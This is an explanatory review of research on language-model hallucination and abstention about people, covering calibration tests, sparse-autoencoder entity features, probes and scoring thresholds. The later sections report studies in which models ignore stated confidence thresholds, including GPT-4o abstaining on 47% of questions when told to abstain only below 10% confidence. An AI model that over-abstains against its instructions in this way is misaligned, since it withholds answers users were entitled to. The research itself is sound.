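Şenol and colleagues ran their main test in August 2026 on 14 models, with search, tools and extended reasoning turned off. They asked 3,000 questions, split equally among invented people and things, events after the model's training, obscure true facts, and values they had removed from a supplied document. A good model should abstain on most of these questions, although some models knew some of the obscure facts.

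To measure calibration, the researchers looked only at answers that a model gave without hedging. They sorted these answers into ten groups by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and 40 at 50%, and half the answers in each group are correct. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 40 percentage points in the first group and matches it in the second, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24 points.

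| Model | Abstained or hedged | Wrong without hedging | Correct when it answered without hedging | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 39% | 14 points |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 20% | 42 points |
| DeepSeek V4 | 57% | 32% | 24% | 55 points |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% | 20% | 42 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 12% | 37 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 57% | 39% | 9% | 74 points |

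The fourth column follows from the published scores. Gemma's result is the most extreme. Only 9% of its unhedged answers were right, and its calibration error of 74 points implies an average stated confidence of around 83% if it was overconfident throughout.

Şenol and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a model abstained or hedged and how well calibrated it was, although 14 models are too few to rule one out. Claude 4.5 Haiku abstained or hedged the most, but when it did answer, its stated confidence was no better calibrated than GPT-4o's. GPT-5.4-mini had the second-lowest rate of abstaining and hedging and the second-best calibration. A developer who chooses a model because it often says "I don't know" therefore shouldn't assume that its other answers deserve more trust.

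These error rates are much higher than we should expect for ordinary questions. In half of the test, every unhedged answer was wrong by design, because the subject didn't exist or the answer was missing from the document. The program that sorted the responses also made mistakes. Two people checked a sample of 560 responses, and the labels they agreed on, with some help from AI, put the rate of abstaining and hedging about 14 percentage points higher on average than the program's labels did. The program's errors seem to have favoured the Claude models, but those models still took the top four places under the human labels.

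Models were much better at noticing that a document lacked an answer. They abstained or hedged on 96.6% of questions when researchers had removed the answer from the document, and they answered 99.2% of the matched questions correctly when it was restored. A model that looks up Venderby may well notice that a web page doesn't give her birthday, even if it would have guessed the date from memory. But being good at noticing missing answers doesn't guarantee being good at handling questions about invented people and things. Amazon's Nova Pro ranked first on the document questions and tenth on the invented ones.

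### Famous, ordinary and invented people

In Staufer and Morehouse's test, GPT-4o was generally less confident about the EU residents than about famous people, but more confident than about invented people. Its confidence about the residents formed two clusters, one higher and one lower. The researchers suggest that some residents had a larger online presence, or that the model treated some attributes differently. The residents often chose attributes that can be guessed from a name, so the higher-confidence cluster may include people the model had never read about.

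For famous people, the match between confidence and accuracy varied greatly by attribute. On birthdates, GPT-4o and GPT-5 had average confidence of at least 0.81, and at least 83% of their answers counted as correct. On step-parents, medical conditions and net worth, confidence was typically between 0.45 and 0.70, while accuracy was often below 20%. Similar confidence in two facts about a person therefore doesn't mean a model is equally reliable on both.

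LMP2's confidence score isn't a probability, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the answers will be right. The results can show that some attributes are much less reliable than their scores suggest, but they can't provide a calibration error like the one Şenol and colleagues calculated.

Şenol and colleagues measured stated confidence as a probability, and their test included 150 questions about invented people. But their main results combine these with questions about invented organisations, places, scientific concepts and works. PersonQA was about real people, but OpenAI's published results included no confidence figures. None of these tests shows how often a current model is right about a private person's birthdate or employer when it reports being 90% sure.

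## What inside a model marks a person as known or unknown?

Researchers with access to a model's weights can examine its internal computations as well as its outputs. In several models, they have found signals that differ between familiar and unfamiliar names before the model starts its answer.

At each of its layers, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A feature is a direction in this list that corresponds to something recognizable, such as basketball or uncertainty. Single numbers are hard to interpret, because each one usually takes part in many features. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of features:

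x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Here each d is the direction of one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately and penalizes it for every feature it uses, so only a few features are active on each token.

### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to study Google's small Gemma 2 models, mainly the 2-billion-parameter version. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. They acknowledge that these labels are rough. A model can guess a fact about a player who never appeared in its training data, or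 have learned a lot about a player but not the facts in the test.

They then recorded which features were active on the last token of each name, and gave every feature a separation score:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate the feature − share of known names that activate it

A feature that is active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. To find features for known entities, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that worked for every type of entity, so they ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and picked the top one. They also excluded features that were often active on ordinary text.

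The scores rose through the early layers, peaked around the ninth of the model's 26, and then levelled off. The best known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "LeBron James". The best unknown-entity feature was active on the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan". It was active more often on songs released after the model's training, as we would expect if it responds to unfamiliarity.

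This shows only that the features correlate with familiarity. To test whether they affect the model's answers, Ferrando and colleagues used steering, which adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model runs. They steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown entities.

- When they raised the **unknown-entity feature**, the model abstained on nearly all the questions. The same change made it abstain on a question about a well-known basketball player.
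- When they raised the **known-entity feature**, the model abstained only slightly less often overall. In one published example, though, it had correctly abstained on a question about Wilson Brown and now invented an answer.
- When they altered the weights so that no part of the model could produce the unknown-entity direction, abstention became much rarer.

The autoencoder had learned these features from the base model, which nobody had trained to abstain, so post-training seems to have connected abstention to an existing signal. Other researchers have started to use the signal in training. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a method that uses it to make models forget information.

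The steering vector was about twice as large as the model's normal activations at those layers, so the experiment shows what the features can do when pushed far beyond their usual range. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The test included only basketball players, and Wikidata has entries for all of the real ones, so none of them was a private person in the ordinary sense.

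### How the signal interferes with recall

A model recalls a fact about a person in roughly three steps. Early layers combine the tokens of the name and gather at the last of them what the model has stored about the person. In later layers, components called attention heads copy the relevant fact from there to the position where the answer will begin. The final layers turn it into a word.

Ferrando and colleagues found that the heads that do the copying attended much more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, even for famous names, and raising the known-entity feature increased it. The unknown-entity feature therefore weakens the step that fetches facts about the person, in addition to making abstention likely. If the model answers anyway, it has less information than the name could provide and is more likely to give an answer that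 is common for that kind of question.

The model made poor use of the signal when the researchers asked it directly whether it knew an entity. When they asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?", or the same about other unknown entities, it leaned towards "yes". Raising either feature moved its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown entities. Asking a model whether it knows a person is therefore a worse test than reading its activations, at least in a model this small.

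### Abstaining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for similar features in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and traced which features contributed to each output. They then checked the results by changing those features in the original model.

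Without the usual chat format, the model behaved like a base model and completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When asked the same thing as a chat question, it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name.

The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features by default, whatever the question, and these push the model towards an apology. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. The model gives an answer only when features for known people or known answers suppress this default. Michael Jordan's name activates such features, but Michael Batkin's doesn't. The table shows what happened with two questions about sport and two about research papers.

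| Question | Known-entity and known-answer features | "Can't answer" features | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Active | Weak or inactive | "Basketball" |
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Inactive | Active | Abstains |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Inactive | Active | Abstains |
| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | Suppressed | Names a famous paper that he did not write |

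When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed them on the Jordan question, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Claude abstain about Michael Jordan, although a similar change had made Gemma 2 2B abstain about a famous player. Lindsey and colleagues also had to push the features far beyond their normal levels to get clear effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are ones where it worked. Their findings are therefore good evidence that a model can abstain through the default circuit, but that circuit may not explain most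 of Claude's abstentions.

### Familiar people, missing facts

The question about Karpathy is the most relevant one for personal facts. Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher, and Claude named a landmark paper in his field that other people wrote. His name weakly activated the known-entity features, which held back the "can't answer" features even though the model didn't have the fact it needed. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Batson, one of the study's authors, was less familiar to the model, and it correctly declined to answer about him without any intervention.

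A model can get a birthday wrong in the same way. When it reads "Orla Venderby was born on", it processes her name before "was born on", the words that show which fact is wanted. The activity at her name can reflect how familiar she is, but not whether the model has her birthday. If the training text contained hundreds of reports about her work on the council but none that gave her date of birth, her name could still switch off the default of not answering. This may be why chatbots invented a birthday and dissertation titles for Kalai, whose research was certainly covered in their training text.

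Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, measured how hard these errors are to detect. They asked Llama 3 8B 12,293 factual questions, and for each one they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the question. If this changed the model's prediction a lot, the answer depended on what the model associated with the name. They divided the answers into three groups:

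- 3,506 answers were **correct**.
- 1,406 were **wrong but depended on the name** at least as much as correct answers did on average. An example would be that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears with his name because he lived and worked there.
- 7,381 were **wrong and depended little on the name**. The model would produce an answer like this for a person it had hardly read about.

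They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell wrong answers from correct ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a classifier rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on wrong answers that depended little on the name, but only between 0.58 and 0.69 on those that depended on it. For the second group, the probability the model assigned to its answer did no better than chance (0.49).

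A model's activations mostly show whether it is drawing on something it has learned about the person, and a false association looks much like a true one. This matters most for damaging claims. For example, a court reporter's name may appear beside hundreds of other people's crimes, and a model that attributes one of those crimes to the reporter would show few internal signs of guessing.

Errors caused by false associations were concentrated among popular subjects, as measured by visits to their Wikipedia pages. In the least popular group, 94% of answers were wrong and depended little on the name, while only 1% were wrong because of a false association. In the most popular group, 34% were wrong and depended little on the name, and 14% were wrong because of a false association. Probes detect the first kind of error well, and it still made up about seven in ten errors in the most popular group.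 A signal for unfamiliarity would therefore catch most of the errors in this test, but it would miss many of those about the people users ask about most.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, found a similar gap between familiarity and accuracy in four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He asked each model who or what 504 people and places were, split equally among famous, obscure and invented ones. Probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. A simple measure that needs no training, based on how concentrated the activity was among the model's neurons, reached 0.95 or more.

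That measure also separated famous athletes from obscure real ones (0.97 to 1.00), so it wasn't just picking up odd-looking names. It was worse at telling obscure athletes from invented ones (0.70 to 0.82), and the spelling of the names may explain some of the success it did have. A real person with a small public record seems to look much like an invented one to these models.

All four models could tell which athletes were famous, but they differed greatly in how much they knew about those athletes. Brzezinka sampled five answers from each model for each of 42 famous athletes and counted the athletes it described correctly all five times. Under a strict standard, the count was 0 for the smallest model and 2, 10 and 19 for the others. Many of the errors were invented achievements added to a correct identification, such as a championship the athlete had never won. When he tried to predict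 from the activations which famous athletes a model would get wrong, the results varied across models with no clear pattern. With only 42 athletes, he could not have reliably detected a weak signal.

The models had an internal familiarity signal but almost always answered anyway. In 2,520 answers, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented athletes, they abstained twice and hedged once. The prompt called for a one-sentence answer and didn't mention abstaining, which may have discouraged it. But the contrast with Gemma and Claude suggests that a familiarity signal has little effect on answers until post-training connects it to abstention.

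### Predicting errors about a particular fact

A better signal would depend on which fact the user wants. One place to look for it is the end of the question, by which point the model has processed both the name and the attribute.

Ferrando and colleagues tried this with an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, using only questions it had answered. They found a feature that was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown" and "his condition was not disclosed". They had to leave out the basketball players because the model abstained on almost all questions about them, so this result covers no people.

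In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on questions about people. They built their probe in three steps.

1. They gave the model thousands of trivia questions and recorded its activations at the end of each question, before it started to answer.
2. They averaged the activations for questions it went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference as a "correctness direction".
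3. For a new question, they measured how far the activations lay along that direction.

The researchers then asked the models for the birth years of notable people. Although the probe was trained only on trivia questions, it predicted whether the models' answers would be correct with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.83. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.64. A classifier given only the text of the question scored between 0.58 and 0.72, lower than the probe for every model. When a model answered "I don't know", its activations usually lay far towards the incorrect end.

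It isn't clear how much the probe's score reflects knowledge of the specific fact. The correct answers with the highest scores were about people like Einstein and Darwin, and a probe that measured only fame would also do fairly well, since models get birth years right more often for famous people. To separate the two, researchers would have to test several facts about the same person and see whether the score falls for the ones the model lacks. The labels also contain errors. One published example gives 1962 as the correct birth year of the painter Kazimir Malevich, who died in 1935. Even when a model can give the right year, it may not be able to give the day.

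In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) use a probe that estimates, as the model writes, the probability that each token belongs to an invented name, date, place or citation. In the phrase "born in 2002", for instance, the probe can learn to flag only the final digits. They trained it on long answers in which another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had used web search to label each of these items as supported or not.

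The simple version of the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, and a version that also made small changes to the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.71 and takes far more computing. A chatbot could use such a probe to stop before it finishes writing an invented birthdate.

The labels were good but far from perfect. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 items. When the researchers planted errors in Wikipedia passages, Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered items. The labels also pose a problem for private people, because the researchers counted an item as hallucinated if the search found too little information to judge it. A true birthdate that appears nowhere on the web would therefore get the same label as an invented one, so a high score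 from such a probe would not show that the date is false.

### Neurons, languages and larger models

Some researchers have tried to trace hallucination to individual neurons, which would be easier to monitor than directions spread over thousands of numbers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could reliably predict its hallucinations. They found the same neurons in base models and linked them to over-compliance, a tendency to go along with requests when the model should not.

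Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the work on two models with 4 billion parameters each. They too could predict hallucinations from a handful of neurons, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and the set of questions. But the method didn't identify a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 selected in Google's Gemma 3, 19 were closely correlated with neurons that weren't selected, and none appeared in the results for all three sets of questions.

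Switching off the selected neurons also did little, lowering Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. A developer could use the selected neurons as a warning sign of hallucination, but removing them is unlikely to stop it.

Neurons for particular people and places may be easier to identify. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells" in early layers, each tied to one entity. Suppressing an entity's cell made the model lose its facts about that entity in 131 of 200 cases. One cell responded to different spellings of Barack Obama's name, and another responded to Paris in several languages. If this holds for less famous people, a model would link variants of a person's name to one stored identity, which would help with typos but could also make the model confuse two people with similar names.

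The signals partly carry over between languages. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate questions with a true premise from questions with a false one, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?" A probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English but 79% accurate in Khmer, even at the layer where transfer worked best. A familiarity monitor built in English would therefore need testing in each language before anyone relied on it.

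Xiao and colleagues also found that models answered more of the false-premise questions correctly after a hint that the premise might be false. For one 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy in Vietnamese rose from 20% to 44%. Xiao and colleagues think this shows that models underuse the information in their activations, though the hint also gave the model new information.

Whether a model knows a person seems to depend little on the language of the question. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) counts a person as recognized only if the model gives a specific fact it could not have guessed. When the researchers translated their prompt into Chinese for 240 entities, no group's recognition rate changed by more than four percentage points.

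Outsiders can't read the activations of most leading commercial models, so they have to rely on what the models write. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) asked three recent models whether they recognized public figures and invented people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 claimed to recognize roughly 5% of the invented names, while Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognize 14% to 20%. The models recognized nearly all the real public figures, so their main error was claiming to recognize invented people.

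When a name nearly matched a famous person's, Claude Sonnet 5.5 treated it as the famous person's in 66% of cases, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 95%. This is sensible if the user made a typo, but dangerous if the name belongs to somebody else. In Gemma 2 2B, "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity feature. The two tests measured different things, but they suggest that results on misspelt names in a small model may not apply to a large one.

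### Does confidence control abstention?

The steering experiments with Gemma 2 and Claude changed how familiar an entity seemed. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked whether a model's confidence in a specific answer also determines whether it abstains. They turned SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, into a four-option multiple-choice test.

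In the first round, GPT-4o had to pick one of four answers to each of 1,000 questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers used separate questions to rescale the probability of the option it chose, so that this probability matched its accuracy. In the second round, they repeated the 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 69.1%.

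Confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second much better than anything else the researchers tried, including the difficulty and subject of the question. They fitted this curve:

probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^(4.87 × (confidence − 0.77)))

At a confidence of 77%, which the researchers call its indifference point, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer and to abstain. Its abstention rate falls gradually as confidence rises. According to the curve, it would abstain about 73% of the time at a confidence of 57%, and still about 27% of the time at 97%. GPT-4o can therefore answer one question and abstain on another even when its confidence is the same for both.

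GPT-4o's 77% would probably have been lower with a prompt that encouraged guessing. The instructions included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, followed by "It's better to be safe than sorry," although every question had a correct answer.

GPT-4o's activations aren't public, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B to test for cause and effect. They compared its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added the difference to its activations on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed it hardest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they pushed it hardest towards high confidence.

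The model's accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. For every 100 questions, it gave about 60 more answers, and about half of those were right. An artificially unconfident model avoids many errors, but in this test it also declined nearly as many questions it could have answered correctly.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect of steering to a shift in confidence, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks, because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the "abstain" option, and the model abstains when that option is the most probable. A large enough shift therefore leads to abstention almost by definition. They also built the steering direction from the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so it may contain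 a plain tendency to choose "abstain". The GPT-4o result avoids this problem because the researchers measured confidence before abstaining was an option, but it shows only a correlation.

In all four models analysed, the model's stated confidence also helped to predict whether it would abstain, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities, although it was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The activations just before the answer contained more information than either measure.

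Models also differed in how readily they abstained. The researchers dropped Llama 3.1 70B from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. In a final round, they told each model to abstain when its confidence was below a given level, and Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the instruction until they reworded it. A model with an internal signal of confidence therefore may not follow a developer's rule about when to use it.

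Multiple choice is also easier than most questions about people, because the model can recognize the right answer among the four options, and a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. A user who asks for Venderby's birthday offers no options, and nobody has yet measured the indifference point of GPT-4o or its successors on open-ended questions like that.

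## How sure should a model be before it answers, and when should it hedge?

How sure a model should be depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with what a right one is worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

The model should answer only when this is more than the 0 points it gets for abstaining, which happens when

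p > L / (1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call the right-hand side the correctness threshold. With a penalty of 3, one wrong answer cancels three right ones, so a model that is right three times out of four breaks even.

| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Correctness threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that could reject an input. A test can also set the threshold by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.75, a model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure. GPT-4o's indifference point of 77% on multiple-choice questions would suit a test with a penalty of about 3.3 points for each wrong answer.

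The formula needs the true probability of being right, but a model has only its own estimate. If a model is right 45% of the time when it is 70% confident, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, it will answer when it should abstain.

### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

An ordinary accuracy test counts right answers and treats "I don't know" as an error. A wrong answer therefore carries no penalty, and the confidence threshold for answering is zero. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever the model believes, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right.

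In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, o4-mini was two percentage points more accurate than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But if each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. The newer model would score higher with any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer.

The most widely used tests put cautious models at a disadvantage. Of ten influential benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even WildBench's grading instructions suggest 3 or 4 points out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains hallucinations. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, so a method that replaces wrong guesses with "I don't know" can seem to make a model worse.

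This incentive is strong, but developers can resist it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor.

### A date, a season or nothing

A model that is unsure of the exact answer can give a less precise one. For example, a user might ask for the birthday of Corvin Tessaly, an invented cellist. The model's only clue is a newspaper report of a birthday concert on 12 October. Musicians often hold such concerts on a convenient evening near their birthday, so the model is 30% sure of 12 October and 90% sure that the birthday is in the autumn.

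With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a model that is 30% sure of the date scores 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 on average if it gives the date. Suppose "in the autumn" is worth 0.3 points when it is right, because it tells the user much less than a date would. If the model is 90% sure of the season, that answer scores 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 on average, which beats both the date and abstaining at this penalty, though the best reply changes with the penalty.

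| Penalty (L) | "12 October" | "In the autumn" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0.30** | 0.27 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.40 | **0.17** | 0 |
| 3 | −1.80 | −0.03 | **0** |
| 9 | −6.00 | −0.63 | **0** |

Naming the season is the best reply when the penalty is between 0.05 and 2.7 points. Outside that range, the model should either guess the date or abstain.

More generally, if a reply earns v points when right and loses L points when wrong, the model should give it only when its probability of being right exceeds L/(v + L). A vague reply earns less than a precise one, so it needs a higher probability of being right. With a penalty of 3, "in the autumn" would need a probability of 91%, and Tessaly's 90% is just below that.

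The value of 0.3 is an assumption and would differ between users. A friend who wants to know roughly when to buy a present might value the season at 0.8, while someone filling in a date field can't use it. A wrong season may also do less harm than a wrong date, which would make hedging more attractive than the table suggests.

Most tests would not give a vague answer such as "in the autumn" even 0.3 points. Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to a reply that leaves out doubtful details or asks for clarification. Their own scheme has only three outcomes (correct, incorrect and abstain), but they would like future tests to assess phrases such as "I would guess".

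### One threshold doesn't suit every claim

Some tests take a point off for every wrong answer, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on all questions. Kalai and colleagues consider this better than no penalty but still wrong for many uses. They point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift.

The harm done by a wrong fact about a person depends on how the user will use it. In a pub quiz, a wrong birthday is usually no worse than a blank, so the model should give its best guess. On a visa form, a wrong date can get the application rejected, whereas "I don't know" only sends the user to look for a birth certificate. If the user would accept one wrong date for every nine right ones, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

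Falsely reporting a conviction is far worse. Suppose one false report does as much harm as 99 true ones do good. A model should then report a conviction only when it is at least 99% sure. If its confidence is accurate, about one in every hundred reports it makes at exactly 99% will wrongly say that someone was convicted.

It is also doubtful whether we should add up the points in this case. A user who guesses in a quiz gains from right answers and loses from wrong ones. But when a model reports criminal convictions, its users benefit from the 99 true reports, while the false one harms an innocent person who has no reason to accept that trade.

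A 99% threshold is useful only if a model's confidence reliably distinguishes 99% from 90%. The best-calibrated model tested by Şenol and colleagues had a calibration error of 14 percentage points, and no current model's stated confidence seems accurate enough for claims about crimes. A safer rule is to report a conviction only from a reliable document that clearly identifies the person, however high the model's confidence from memory.

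### How can a model know the stakes?

One objection to setting a model's threshold by the stakes is that the model doesn't know them. "When is Corvin Tessaly's birthday?" looks the same whether the user is doing a quiz or filling in a form. Kalai and colleagues accept that users rarely specify a threshold and that judging the severity of different harms is hard.

Sometimes the model can ask what the answer is for, but this is worth the user's time only if the reply would change what the model does. If the model is 30% confident in a date, the reply matters because the model should give the date for a quiz but abstain for a form. There is no need to ask when the model is 99.9% confident, since it should answer in both cases.

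A model can also state its uncertainty and let the user decide what to do. If it says "Possibly 12 October, but I'm only about 30% sure", a quiz player can write down the date and a visa applicant can look it up. This works only if users heed the warning, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model may do better to withhold low-confidence answers from users who don't.

The stated confidence also has to be accurate, which is difficult on unfamiliar subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict whether they would answer multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence tracked their accuracy. In other subject areas, it tracked how strongly they favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right. A model trained this way may report high confidence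 in a false claim that it always associates with a person's name.

Asking the user a question or stating uncertainty does little to protect someone outside the conversation, because the user may repeat a false accusation without the model's warning. But the model can tell from the accusation itself that an error would be serious, even if it doesn't know the user's purpose. Not knowing the purpose therefore matters least for the most damaging claims. A developer can require high confidence by default for claims about crimes, and let the context lower the threshold for birthdays.

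### Telling models the penalty

If the problem is that models lack information about the penalty for an error, we can state it in the question. Kalai and colleagues call a question an open rubric when its wording makes clear how errors and abstentions will count. In February 2026 they tested four leading models on SimpleQA, first without a scoring rule and then with rules that set thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%. They used each model's default settings, so the results are not a careful ranking.

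They also tested a simple way of reducing hallucination:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the user gets the first answer. Otherwise the user gets "I don't know".

The table shows the average score per question, with and without this consistency check.

| Model | No rule stated, no penalty: without → with check | Rule stated, penalty of 1: without → with check |
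|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check prevented many errors, but it also removed some correct answers, so it lowered the accuracy of all four models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised every score. When the instructions told the models always to answer, the researchers instead had the model pick the better of its two attempts, which raised accuracy by one or two points.

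Telling the models the rule raised their scores even without the check. When the researchers applied a penalty of 1 without telling the models, GPT-5 scored 0.05 and Grok 4 scored 0.02. When they announced it, the scores rose to 0.18 and 0.22.

The models did much worse at higher penalties. They generally abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the check all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right at a penalty of 3, or fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being right and followed the rule would have scored above zero on average, or zero if it abstained on every question.

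Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but a model could also judge its chances correctly and then fail to apply the threshold. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tried to separate these causes in small open models, using the same wording for the scoring rule. The main test covered 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In half the prompts, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on 500 questions.

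| Instructions | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line had a very large effect, but the size of the threshold had almost none. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less at 90% than at 50%. They were also inconsistent on an average of 13.5% of the questions, abstaining at one threshold and then answering at a stricter one. A developer who saw only the 91% abstention rate at the 75% threshold might think the models were following the rule.

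Moon then removed the need to estimate confidence by showing each model its earlier answer, telling it the probability that the answer was right, and asking whether to give it under the stated rule. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three percentage points. Poor confidence estimates therefore can't fully explain why these models ignored the threshold.

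These results don't carry over directly to the leading models, which responded to the threshold in the Nature experiment. But larger models can also depart from a stated threshold. Moon cites a result from Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o was told to abstain only when its confidence was below 10%, yet abstained on 47% of questions. The questions had four options, so even a blind guess would have been right 25% of the time.

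A separate program, rather than the model, can apply the confidence threshold. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be true, corrected these estimates using questions with known answers, and released only the answers whose corrected estimate was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this method released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% of the questions, and 82% of those answers were right.

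The correction worked less well on unfamiliar material. When Moon based it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the results at a 75% threshold were worse than abstaining on every question. A developer who tuned a threshold on questions about celebrities might have the same problem with questions about private people.

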